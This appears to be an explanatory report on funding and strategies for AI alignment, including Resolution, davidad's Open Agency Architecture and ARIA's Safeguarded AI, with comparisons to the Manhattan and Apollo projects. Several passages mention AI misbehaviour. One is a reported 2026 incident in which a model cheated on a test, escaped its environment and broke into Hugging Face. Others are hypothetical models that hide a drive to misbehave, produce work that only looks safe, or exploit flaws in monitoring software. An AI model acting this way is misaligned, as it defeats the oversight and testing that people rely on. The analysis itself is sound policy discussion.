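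Between those two announcements, some of the fund's scientists left. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported in June that researchers from the institute's alignment team had joined with Timaeus, a small research group, to form a new organisation, first called Sequent and then Resolution. Its chief scientist is Geoffrey Irving, who had held the same post at the institute. It is unclear whether the departures caused the change of plan, but the fund had offered its grantees guidance from that team.

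Resolution's founders concede that they know of no approach that is very likely to work by itself, so they want to pursue many and combine partial successes. To illustrate with invented numbers, if five independent approaches each had a 15 per cent chance of working, there would be a 56 per cent chance that at least one worked (1 minus 0.85 to the power of 5). That chance would be lower if the approaches shared a hidden flaw.

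The founders are putting everyone in one organisation so that research moves faster. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they get six exchanges. A few research directors will control hiring and direction in their own areas, which the founders hope will keep the independence of small teams.

Coefficient Giving is the only funder so far, which made it possible to move quickly but also means that one change in its strategy could end the programme. The current strategy is recent. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks in a single year. The conditional $52 million, about a third of the grant, works as a stage gate, meaning that the programme continues only if it meets stated conditions. Those conditions test whether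 Resolution can spend the money, not whether alignment is getting closer. Research results matter more for the next stage, because Resolution plans to seek larger sums only after showing that AI-assisted alignment research works.

### When AI does the research

In 2023, Aschenbrenner complained that too few people were working on alignment. AI systems may now be removing that shortage, and mathematics is an example of what happens when they do.

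Resolution's founders are encouraged by recent mathematical research by frontier models, especially the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem about points in a plane. The AI system behind it ran by itself on a large set of well-defined problems. If such a system attempts 4,000 problems and solves 360, its success rate is 9 per cent. That rate would be poor for a mathematician, but it is excellent when attempts take little effort and somebody can tell which ones succeeded.

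In mathematics, a computer can check a proof. An author using a proof language such as Lean writes every step in a form that a small, trusted program can test against the rules of logic. The program accepts or rejects the proof regardless of the author's reputation or motives. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but this is usually far less work than following the whole argument.

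People have to check proofs that come without such code. If all 360 solutions in the example came without it, one expert spending a week on each would need about seven years.

Most alignment claims, such as "this model will stay honest when it is more capable than its testers", have no formal statement that a proof assistant like Lean could check. Researchers can test a model's behaviour in situations they control, but they cannot stage the dangerous ones. Resolution hopes to prove narrower results, which it calls asymptotic guarantees, that a given method will bring the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level with enough training time and data. Such guarantees exist for some simple learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

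The founders acknowledge the risk of handing research to machines. Choosing a good question takes judgement, and today's models have less of it than the best people. Errors of judgement are also hard to spot, even when an AI system is not trying to deceive anyone. The founders cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by Bowkis and colleagues.

Extra labour does not fix this. Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 safety methods, of which 50 work, and a test passes 90 per cent of the good methods and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Then 45 good methods and 95 bad ones pass, so only 32 per cent of those that pass are good. If the researchers propose 10,000 methods with the same success rate, ten times as many of each pass, and the share that are good is still 32 per cent. Adding a second test of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first's, leaves about 40 good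 methods and 10 bad ones, which raises the share to 81 per cent.

Resolution calls for both theory and experiment, roughly so that a bad idea has to pass two different kinds of test. If both tests miss the same flaws, though, the second adds little. A model that had learned to produce work that merely looks safe would cause more false passes in both.

Meeting the deadline therefore depends on how quickly research can be checked as well as produced. AI makes it much easier to write proposals and run experiments, but people with the experience to judge them remain scarce. Access to the newest models, on which the most important tests have to run, is also scarce. An outside programme can get that access only if a developer grants it, so even purely technical work eventually needs some kind of agreement, though a contract with one company is a much smaller agreement than a treaty with China.

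### Measuring each other's bombs

Technical work might also help bring about the agreements it lacks. It can give governments tools to verify that the other side is keeping a deal, and it can supply evidence of danger that both rivals accept.

Nuclear testing offers a precedent for the first. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but the United States did not ratify it for years. Each country estimated the size of the other's explosions from distant seismic recordings, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

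Part of the trouble was that the hard, old rock under the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada. An analyst who used a conversion based on Nevada tests would overestimate the size of Soviet explosions, and American seismologists disagreed about how much to correct for this.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions at close range. Soviet scientists came to Nevada for a test on 17 August, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September. Both bombs had planned yields of 100 to 150 kilotons. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which the spreading shock wave crushes a long cable in a hole near the bomb. Instruments time how fast the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock and, from that, the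 yield. Seismic stations recorded the same explosions, so each country gained a reference point for correcting its distant measurements.

The two governments then signed a new verification protocol to the treaty in June 1990. It allowed each to take such close-range measurements when the other planned a test above 50 kilotons, and to send inspectors for tests above 35 kilotons. The treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

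The experiment shows that measurement can remove an obstacle to a deal, but not that it can make rivals want one. The two countries had settled on 150 kilotons long before, and they needed a further agreement in May 1988 just to run the experiment. Relations had also improved greatly under Mikhail Gorbachev, and the scientists were helping two governments that already wanted to finish a treaty.

The quantity to be measured was also unusually convenient, because it was a single number with a physical effect that the host could hardly fake in front of visitors. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power used to train a model, and engineers could build and test ways to measure it before any treaty exists. For instance, an American and a Chinese laboratory might each let the other's engineers try to tell from a data centre's power use and network traffic whether it was training a model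 or serving customers. There is no such measurement of whether a model is aligned, so a treaty could limit computing power much sooner than it could require AI to be safe.

Some money is going to the diplomatic side of this work. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals worth about $10 million, suggests that countries other than the United States and China could serve as neutral parties in verification. The call's total is a sixteenth of Resolution's grant, and it covers many other topics.

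The hope for shared evidence is harder to support. Karnofsky thought a single convincing demonstration could do a great deal for standards. His example was a model that seems to lose its bad habits in training, until researchers examine its internal workings and find that it still looks for chances to misbehave unseen. In 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The incident was alarming and public, yet governments have not agreed to hold back as a result. The model was cheating on a test, which is less serious than pursuing a hidden plan, so a starker case might have more effect. But people who already disagree about the danger can also disagree about what a demonstration proves.

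### Could the research speed up the race?

The main worry about proceeding without an agreement is that technical work on alignment may speed up AI development, leaving less time for the alignment work still to be done. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly as a safety technique, and Resolution still describes it as today's primary alignment technique. But it also helped turn awkward text generators into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use, which brought more money and competitors into the field.

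An automated alignment researcher has the same double use, since a system that can plan and run experiments on honesty can also plan and run experiments on making models more capable. Its owner decides how to divide its time, and OpenAI's handling of Superalignment suggests how an owner under commercial pressure might divide it. The net effect of any method depends on how much it speeds up both safety research and the arrival of dangerous systems. A method that saves a year of safety research but brings the dangerous system forward by eighteen months leaves everyone six months worse off.

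Research programmes can also make people feel safer than they are. One reader replied to Aschenbrenner that the belief that alignment is solvable encourages companies to continue and reassures politicians that clever people are dealing with the problem. Hammond's plan is more directly dangerous because it would have the government train the most powerful models in the world on purpose. He accepted that this might lead straight to superintelligence, and preferred to take that risk under controlled conditions.

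Karnofsky argues that most people building AI are not very concerned about catastrophe and will carry on regardless, so one careful company that avoids releasing anything ahead of its rivals adds little to the pace of AI development. This is plausible for a small participant, but much less so for a national project costing billions, which rival governments would notice and probably try to match.

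The objection also applies more strongly to some kinds of work than others. Better ways to monitor chips or protect models from theft do little to make AI more capable, and theory about why training goes wrong may do only somewhat more. Automated researchers that can work on anything, and methods that make models more useful to customers, are the most likely to speed up the race. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after reviewing whether a result could do harm, but it can apply that rule only to its own work.

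Irving does not think research is a reason to give up on restraint. He told 80,000 Hours that the agreement of fewer than ten people would probably be enough to slow AI down, though he thinks it would be hard to get.

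## What did the Open Agency Architecture require, and what happened to it?

The Open Agency Architecture would have needed far more than ten people to agree. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", published this plan for safe AI in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted an AI system powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI without being a comparable danger itself. The name echoes Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which recommends combining human guidance with AI systems that plan and carry out the work, instead of relying on one opaque agent.

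The plan has four steps:

1. People and AI assistants write a formal model of the world, a mathematical description of the ways in which an AI system's actions could cause harm.
2. Stakeholders negotiate safety requirements and express them in the language of the model.
3. Developers train an AI policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, inside the model.
4. AI systems search for a proof that the policy meets the requirements, and a small, trusted program checks it.

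A requirement might be that the AI has less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. ARIA used this example in 2024 in its first thesis for Safeguarded AI, the programme that grew out of the plan. Scientists can't always put a probability on their theories being wrong, so the world model is a large set of models. The proof has to hold in all of them, whereas ordinary testing covers only the situations that testers think of trying. If the risk is one in a million in 99 models but one in 5,000 in another, the policy fails.

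Most of the requirements would be prohibitions, since the aim is to avoid catastrophe and not to capture everything people value. Davidad compares this to protecting your hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels, which you can do without knowing anything about music.

### What the labs and governments had to agree

The best account of what the plan needed from other people is Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, from April 2023, which draws on long discussions with Davidad. Training an AI system this way would be slow and expensive, so they thought the major labs would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power.

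The labs would also have to stop just when continuing looked most rewarding. Only very capable AI assistants could write the world model, and Kolly and Segerie thought such assistants would already be past the point where AI could start to improve itself. If one lab refused to stop, or if somebody reached that point sooner than expected, the plan could fail quickly.

The plan also needed a process for deciding whose preferences count. Davidad proposed a "bargaining solver", a program that calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each possible policy and picks one where no stakeholder could do better without another doing worse. Stakeholders would then compare the chosen policy with what would probably happen without it, and vote on whether to use it.

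The solver leaves the hardest political choices to people. If one policy is worth 8 points to country A and 2 to country B, and another is worth 5 to each, switching between them helps one country and hurts the other. The choice depends on how much weight each country gets. Kolly and Segerie asked whether the stakeholders should be countries, religions, companies or future generations, and who would speak for them. Davidad suggested citizens' assemblies or elected representatives, but accepted that somebody would have to decide who gets the most bargaining power. These choices are easier if they only concern prohibitions, because people who disagree about how to live may still agree that an AI system should not kill them.

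The roadmap put dates on all this:

| Stage | Date | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Early research | Third quarter of 2023 | Researchers work out the mathematics and build small prototypes |
| 2. Industry projects | Fourth quarter of 2023 | AI companies start projects of their own |
| 3. Lab commitments | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | Labs jointly agree to invest more in the plan |
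| 4. International consortium | 2029 | Companies and countries build the system together |

The roadmap identifies the third stage as the critical one. To reach it, supporters would need respected people inside the labs, introductions to chief executives, a public statement with famous signatories and a worked-out bargaining mechanism. If Kokotajlo's median forecast is right and AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028, the consortium would begin its work under the roadmap's schedule after the period it was supposed to make safe had started.

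Davidad expected the work to be spread across many companies and countries, as in the Apollo programme, because the parts of the design call for different techniques and different labs are good at different ones. A plan that consists of tuning a single model would lead more naturally to a single central laboratory, like the Manhattan Project.

Although the plan was designed for many contributors, ARIA wanted to put the machine-learning work in one secure institution, with strict limits on what it published, because a recipe for AI that reliably meets any specification would also help people with harmful specifications. The mathematical tools would be open to everyone.

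### Could the technology bring about the agreement?

Davidad did not expect governments to commit to an unproven idea. In *AI Neorealism*, his essay on what would count as success, he was optimistic that negotiations could work once a good enough strategy became clear, even if it was less competitive than ordinary AI development. Safeguarded AI was meant to provide the evidence. If it convinced scientists that the safe route was feasible, reasonably quick and profitable along the way, rivals might choose that route out of self-interest.

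ARIA's first thesis includes a small game to show how. Two players each choose between the safe route and mainstream AI development. A score of 1 means winning the race with a mainstream system that behaves as intended, and 0 means catastrophe. The table gives a player's expected score:

| Player's choice | Rival takes the safe route | Rival takes the mainstream route |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
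| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The scores assume a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe from mainstream development and a 0.6 per cent chance from the safe route. For ten years, players on the safe route earn about 17 per cent of what unrestricted AI would bring in. A player that loses the race to a mainstream rival keeps a tenth of the value if there is no catastrophe. If both race, each wins half the time and half of all races end in catastrophe, so each can expect 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.28.

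If both players take the safe route, a player that leaves it lowers its own score from 0.66 to 0.51. But if both are racing, stopping alone also lowers a player's score, from 0.28 to 0.08. So even if the research programme succeeded completely, players who were already racing would keep racing unless each had good reason to think the other would switch too. On these figures, a player has to be at least 57 per cent confident that the other will take the safe route before taking it becomes the better choice.

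The result also depends on how dangerous the players think the race is. With the other numbers unchanged, a player that put the risk of catastrophe below about 34 per cent would do better by racing, even against a rival certain to take the safe route. Davidad told Kolly and Segerie that his argument relied on decision-makers seeing a "nontrivial" chance of catastrophe even for the winner, but his model requires them to see a considerably larger one. The model also assumes that developers will restrain their use of superhuman AI for ten years, a far bigger commitment than a one-year pause in building larger models.

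ARIA wanted its tools to be open source so that rival countries could one day verify proofs about each other's AI systems. A country could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its system met the rules without revealing how the system worked. The country checking the proof would still need a reason to believe that it was about the system actually in use, which ARIA's revised thesis lists as an unsolved problem. Inspectors would also still have to count chips, because a proof about one system can't rule out a second, secret one.

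### What a small agency could do alone

ARIA could start without any of these agreements. It made davidad a programme director, backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million and launched it in mid-2024. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, mostly at universities, on how to describe uncertain systems and write proofs about them. It also paid social scientists and lawyers to study how groups could agree on safety requirements.

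Segerie reviewed progress around the start of 2025 and found the plan on track except for the technology, with coalition-building ahead of schedule. Davidad had public money and a manifesto with prominent backers, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, had become the programme's scientific director. In Segerie's view, this nearly completed the third stage. That seems generous, because the third stage called for commitments from AI labs, and a British agency's grant doesn't bind them. Segerie also concluded that international coordination was an even bigger bottleneck, for this plan and others, than the 2023 account had suggested.

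The technical prototypes were behind schedule. The roadmap had called for a toy version of *Super Mario* with the kind of world model the plan needed, and two years later nobody had published one. Segerie argued that somebody should have built it by then if it was easy, and that people ought to know if it was hard. Neither a commenter who had studied the underlying mathematics for half a year nor Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop that mathematics, could work out what such a game would be. A later update reported that ARIA had asked for a video-game test in a new funding call.

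In June 2025, ARIA invited bids for the machine-learning phase, a single award of £18 million, almost a third of the budget. The winner had to be a British non-profit with world-class cybersecurity, a board whose only mission was to serve humanity, and at least £3.6 million from other funders. For-profit companies could not apply directly, but an AI company could set up a separate non-profit to apply. Applicants had up to ten pages to explain their research and up to 40 to explain their organisation, including how they would work with foreign institutes without adding to the AI race. ARIA had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids.

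ARIA never made the award. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, davidad said that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, and that general-purpose models would soon be able to do much of what the new organisation was supposed to train specialised ones to do. He told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and they stopped after a call with the chief executive.

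In 2026, ARIA also dropped a planned second phase of applications in areas such as energy grids and moved to cybersecurity, where it is now spending £22 million on eight projects. The original idea was to offer a safer way to use powerful AI than an open chatbot. That idea depended partly on developers keeping the riskiest models from the public, and ARIA concluded that this assumption had proved false. Its conclusion is a little too strong, because developers still hold some models back, but they also release models that would have counted as very risky in 2024.

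Davidad became an adviser in April, after almost three years in charge, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start, took over. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* presents such handovers as normal for an agency that usually appoints its directors for three years. Ammann's revised thesis, published in May, moved the £18 million into software tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA now considers timely international agreement on the original approach less likely, and aims to make society more resilient instead.

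The speed of these decisions is a point in favour of starting small. ARIA could abandon a third of its plan within weeks because it had no treaty partners to consult and no large laboratory to close. An international consortium with billions invested would have found that much harder. But the decision also removed the one demanding institution that ARIA could have created by itself, so nobody found out whether a non-profit under those rules could recruit good researchers, keep its work secure and stay independent. The larger requirements also remain untested. No group of labs has paused for the plan or jointly committed to it, and the programme is no longer working towards the roadmap's final deadlines, which are still two and three years away.

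### Was coordination the main problem?

The plan might have failed even if every lab had agreed to it. Davidad thought the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's account found this estimate very implausible. The reviewer also doubted that anyone could prove a robot factory safe in this way, although running one is roughly the minimum a useful AI system should be able to do. The reviewer wanted small prototypes built early because they would probably fail and it would be better to find that out sooner.

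If the software that monitors an AI has a flaw that nobody knows about, the world model will omit it. The AI could then exploit the flaw despite a valid proof that it won't tamper with the software, unless somebody has also formally verified the whole computer. Checking the policy is also hard. Researchers could verify neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million by 2022, but when Kolly and Segerie wrote, similar checks on systems trained to act worked only in simple environments.

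Davidad answered some of these doubts. He said the model could leave out most of physics, because a policy that passed the check would be too cautious to interfere with risky experiments. He also argued in his original proposal that if one of his technical assumptions was wrong, people would find out before using the system, so the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. Nate Soares doubted that the technical hopes would work out, but thought it rare for anyone to have both such hopes and a plan that might be feasible if they were realized.

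AI has since become much better at finding proofs, but people still have to check that the model and the requirements match reality. ARIA expects those checks to matter more as proofs become easier to produce. Its move into cybersecurity avoids some of the difficulty, because software is much easier to describe exactly than a power grid or a society. An American defence programme had already shown that the approach can work there, when its formally verified software withstood attacks by teams of experts, even on a helicopter with people on board.

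## How were the Manhattan and Apollo programmes organised?

Both programmes spread their work widely, although Davidad contrasted Apollo with the Manhattan Project's central laboratory. Los Alamos was only a small part of the Manhattan Project, and industrial companies built and ran the plants that took most of its money. The programmes differed more in what people knew at the start. Apollo's engineers knew roughly what they had to build, while the Manhattan Project's leaders committed to building enormous factories before anyone had produced a chain reaction.

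### What the bomb project started with

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Each split, or fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which may split further atoms in a chain reaction. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999), the US Department of Energy's short official history, reports that American physicists had shown by March 1940 that slow neutrons split uranium-235, a form that makes up one part in 140 of natural uranium. A bomb would need concentrated uranium-235, and a single machine using the laboratory equipment of 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram.

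The American government began cautiously. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb, Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in October 1939, and its first research grant was $6,000. British scientists then did much of the work of planning a bomb. In July 1941 their MAUD Committee reported that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would be enough for one, and that it might be ready by the end of 1943. Britain could not spare the resources to build it during the war, but the report helped persuade the Americans to try.

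In November 1941, scientists advising the US government estimated that an all-out effort could produce bombs within three or four years, and that the plants to separate uranium would cost $50–100 million. The first bomb exploded three years and eight months later, within the predicted time, but the uranium plants cost about $1 billion by the Brookings figures, 10 to 20 times the estimate.

The United States entered the war in December 1941, which gave the Manhattan Project money with almost no debate, first claim on scarce materials and the legal power to take land. The project could also use institutions that already existed. The Army Corps of Engineers had spent two years building camps and munitions plants, and companies such as DuPont knew how to build and run large chemical works.

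The Manhattan Project, however, began without most of the knowledge it needed. The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, and a month later it chose Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, to run the project. On 5 October, Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the material needed for each bomb. They thought they were right to within a factor of ten, so if they estimated 100 pounds, the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes Groves comparing himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests.

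By November, the leaders had decided to skip the pilot stage and go straight from research to full-scale production, even though Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did not achieve the first self-sustaining chain reaction until December.

### Several routes at once

The Manhattan Project used parallel approaches, funding several competing technical routes at once because nobody knew which would work. It had three possible routes to enriched uranium and two to plutonium, an artificial element that can also sustain a chain reaction, according to Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020). In May 1942, James Conant, one of the scientists directing the research, wrote to his colleague Vannevar Bush that all five looked equally promising. Unforeseen delays might make one route six months or a year slower than another, so dropping a few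 might mean keeping the slow ones.

Pursuing a second route in parallel can save time even if every route is sure to work eventually. Suppose, for illustration, that each route is equally likely to take two years or three. One route alone takes two and a half years on average. With two independent routes, the faster one takes two years and three months on average. A third route saves about another six weeks, and a fourth only about three weeks more.

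Economists at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, reached a similar conclusion in the 1950s. They found that the value of extra routes falls quickly after three or four. One of them, Richard Nelson, used the bomb project as an example and thought that trying several routes at once was best suited to cases when little is known and time is short. If there is more time, he recommended doing more background research before starting development.

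On the Manhattan Project, Groves's rule when choosing between a good method and a promising one was to build both, because time mattered more than money, according to the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. Hewlett and Anderson had access to classified files, but The President and the Bomb, a website on nuclear history, advises treating their account as a first draft, which government officials could amend.

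The Manhattan Project built two kinds of uranium separation plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. One bent streams of charged uranium atoms in a magnetic field, which deflects the lighter uranium-235 slightly more. The other pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. The project also built reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium in case uranium separation failed.

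By spring 1944, neither plant was enriching enough uranium. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested adding thermal diffusion, a method that the project had earlier passed over and that the physicist Philip Abelson had been developing for the Navy. It used a difference in temperature to separate the two forms of uranium, but could enrich uranium only a little. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant.

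The new plant raised the share of uranium-235 from about 0.7 to 0.9 per cent. That was still too low for a bomb, but it gave the next plant material with about a quarter more uranium-235. By spring 1945, uranium was passing through all three processes in turn, and Lenfle thinks this combination very probably saved the uranium route.

The Manhattan Project ran its uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in series, although managers who fund parallel approaches usually expect to pick one and close the rest. The plants worked better in series than as competitors because each enriched uranium to a different level. The uranium and plutonium routes could not be combined this way, so the project pursued both to the end. Lenfle argues that managing parallel approaches like this requires someone who can see all of them and move resources between them.

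### Groves's powers

Groves ran the Manhattan Project. Stephen Johnson writes in *The Secret of Apollo* that Groves administered it with a staff of three and took the main decisions with a small committee of Bush, Conant and officers from the armed services. He could give the project's orders the highest wartime priority, and the president supported him when other departments complained. His headquarters was small for a project that had nearly 130,000 people working on it at its peak in mid-1944, most of them in construction. The project cost about $2 billion before the Army handed it to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission at the start of 1947.

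Such a small headquarters depended on its contractors. Tennessee Eastman ran the electromagnetic plant, and Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant. DuPont designed and built Hanford while scientists were still working out the processes it would use. Groves wrote that he always assumed a step would succeed long before there was any real basis for thinking so, because waiting for proof would have taken too long. Some of the money therefore went to projects that could have failed completely, including one that nearly did.

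### Los Alamos changes course

Los Alamos began work on three bomb designs in spring 1943. Its first priority was a gun that fired one piece of nuclear material into another. A small group worked on implosion, in which explosives crush a plutonium core evenly from all sides. An even smaller group studied the hydrogen bomb, which nobody expected to be ready during the war.

In April 1944, the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously at five times the rate of those in earlier samples, which researchers had made in a particle accelerator. In a gun-type bomb, the two pieces of plutonium would start reacting before they met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July it was clear that a plutonium gun would never work, which left the project without a design for a plutonium bomb. The gun design could still use uranium, but the uranium plants could not yet deliver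 the material it needed.

Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in two weeks. He had first arranged it in loose departments, like a university, to suit scientists who were used to independence. In the reorganisation, he moved most of the staff to work on implosion, in divisions organised around the finished weapon and under stronger managers. He could do this quickly because a team had already studied implosion for more than a year, and because the uranium gun had become a fairly ordinary engineering job that needed fewer people.

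On 18 July, Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that the results were new and might be wrong, so the laboratory should wind down work on the plutonium gun in a way that would let it restart. If the laboratory reversed the decision within the next month, it was to lose no more than a month's work.

The laboratory settled the implosion design around the end of February 1945 and tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July. The explosion had a force equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT. A uranium gun bomb, which nobody had tested as a whole, destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. A plutonium implosion bomb destroyed Nagasaki three days later.

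In 1942 the Manhattan Project needed the authority to reorganise, but its final structure could wait until people knew more about plutonium. If Groves had insisted on a final organisation chart before starting, he would have based it on a bomb design that the project later abandoned.

### An agreement that came second

Britain and the United States also formalised their partnership late. They had shared research in 1941, but by early 1943 the Americans had restricted the exchange, as their own project outgrew the British one. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943, eleven months after Groves took charge and after construction at Oak Ridge and Hanford had begun.

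Britain and the United States promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it only if both agreed. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would oversee the cooperation. Canada did not sign the agreement, but it had a seat because it supplied uranium and hosted part of the research. British scientists then joined the American laboratories, including Los Alamos.

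The Manhattan Project could begin before the agreement with Britain because the Americans did not need British permission and the two countries already shared an enemy. The agreement probably sped up the bomb, but it can't have been a precondition for starting work. The project had no agreement of any kind with Germany, the rival it was racing, and its leaders kept the work secret from the Soviet Union, an ally.

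They also had little idea how far ahead they were. According to Gosling, German scientists were hardly closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, but an Allied intelligence mission established this only in 1944. For most of the project, then, fear of a German bomb justified spending that might have slowed if they had known more.

### What Apollo inherited

Apollo had a visible rival in the Soviet Union, which put Yuri Gagarin into orbit in April 1961, before any American had flown in space. In May, a few weeks after the first American spaceflight, which lasted 15 minutes, President Kennedy committed the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. The goal had a deadline and a result that anyone with a television could check, but it left the method entirely to the engineers.

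NASA had an answer ready because it had considered a crewed Moon landing in 1959 and begun concept studies in 1960, as The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* recounts. American Spacecraft's *A Meaning for Apollo*, republished from a NASA history, describes the technology as difficult but largely within reach in 1961, though managing it would be harder. Engineers still needed much better rockets, computers and heat-resistant materials, but they already knew that the laws of physics allowed a landing.

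The agency also had laboratories. It had opened in 1958, taking over research centres from an older government body for aeronautics, and by 1960 it also had the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and Wernher von Braun's rocket team in Alabama. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* shows how much it then added:

| | 1960 | Mid-1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $0.5 billion | $5.2 billion (1965) |
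| Government staff | 10,000 | 36,000 (1966) |
| Contractors' staff | 36,500 | 376,700 (1965) |

NASA created a new spacecraft centre near Houston and a rocket test site in Mississippi, and greatly enlarged its launch site in Florida. At the peak, about 400,000 people worked on Apollo, roughly nine in ten for contractors. Apollo started with an existing organisation that could grow about ninefold in five years, whereas the Manhattan Project had to build its main laboratory and factories on empty land.

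### Paying for a decade

Congress funded the Manhattan Project knowing little about what it was paying for, whereas NASA had to ask publicly for Apollo's money every year. According to Lambright's *Managing America to the Moon*, NASA's administrator, James Webb, saw Kennedy's speech as the start of a short period of political goodwill rather than a lasting commitment, and he used that period to sign most of the big contracts before the end of 1961.

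Webb also spread the programme's benefits. NASA put its spacecraft centre in the Houston area, home of the congressman who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the agency's budget. Grants for doctoral students won support in universities, where some scientists thought Apollo was a waste. NASA could defend each choice on technical grounds, but together the choices gave many people a reason to keep the programme going.

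The coalition had limits. In 1963, Kennedy suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union might cooperate in space instead of competing. Members of Congress who already wanted to cut NASA's budget used the suggestion to argue for cuts. Webb and his allies prevented a cut, but the budget rose by much less than NASA had asked for. The offer also failed to bring about cooperation with the Soviet Union. Much of Apollo's support depended on rivalry with the Soviet Union, so even a tentative move towards cooperation put its funding at risk.

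The Planetary Society puts Apollo's total cost at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* counts $20.6 billion of this as direct research and development and the rest as other costs, such as buildings, operations and the tracking network. This split helps explain why published totals differ. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing. If all the money had been spent that year, the total would be roughly $250 billion at today's consumer prices, about seven times the cost of the Manhattan Project. The Planetary Society's own adjusted figure is $309 billion because it uses an index of aerospace costs.

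### Choosing a way to the Moon

NASA did not know how it would reach the Moon when Kennedy set the goal. It considered three methods. A huge new rocket could fly there directly, but would take too long to develop. Smaller rockets could carry parts into orbit around the Earth, where crews would assemble them. Or one rocket could send two craft into orbit around the Moon. A small lander would go down to the surface, then return and dock with the main craft, which would wait in orbit with the fuel for the journey home.

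NASA called this last method lunar-orbit rendezvous. It saved a great deal of weight, because fuel left in orbit did not have to land and take off again, but it required docking two craft far from any help. Webb let his engineers argue until they united behind one method, and in 1962 they chose lunar-orbit rendezvous. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought it too risky and took his objection to the president, who backed Webb.

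NASA studied the routes on paper rather than building two in full, as Groves had, because it had time and the differences in weight were easier to calculate than the behaviour of plutonium. The method it chose depended on docking, which it learned after committing to the method, by practising in Earth orbit on its two-man Gemini flights.

### The programme office

Landis writes in *50 years after the Eagle landed* that Apollo was behind schedule and over budget almost from the beginning. The head of human spaceflight left in 1963 after quarrelling with Webb over money. His replacement, George Mueller, came from the missile industry, and NASA asked the Air Force for Samuel Phillips, the general who had run the Minuteman missile programme, to direct Apollo.

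They brought methods that the Air Force had learned from expensive mistakes. In the 1950s, its missile chief, Bernard Schriever, had overlapped research, testing and production, much as Groves had. Johnson recounts that Schriever needed 38 approvals or concurrences to develop test facilities, until new rules in 1955 sent decisions through a single committee and an annual plan. Development then moved quickly, but engineers often agreed design changes with contractors in conversation, so the contracts no longer matched the work. Costs overran, and an alarming number of test missiles failed.

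Those failures pushed the Air Force towards strict testing, inspection and control of changes. Johnson calls the resulting mixture systems management, and defines it as a way to quickly produce something new and dependable at a predictable cost. Apollo therefore started with a management method as well as laboratories, though NASA took more than two years to adopt the method fully.

Phillips's Apollo programme office had authority over design, purchasing, testing, manufacturing and operations, and directed more than 500 contractors, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*. Its managers treated cost, schedule and reliability as linked. Kennedy had fixed the date and lives depended on reliability, so they had to accept higher costs.

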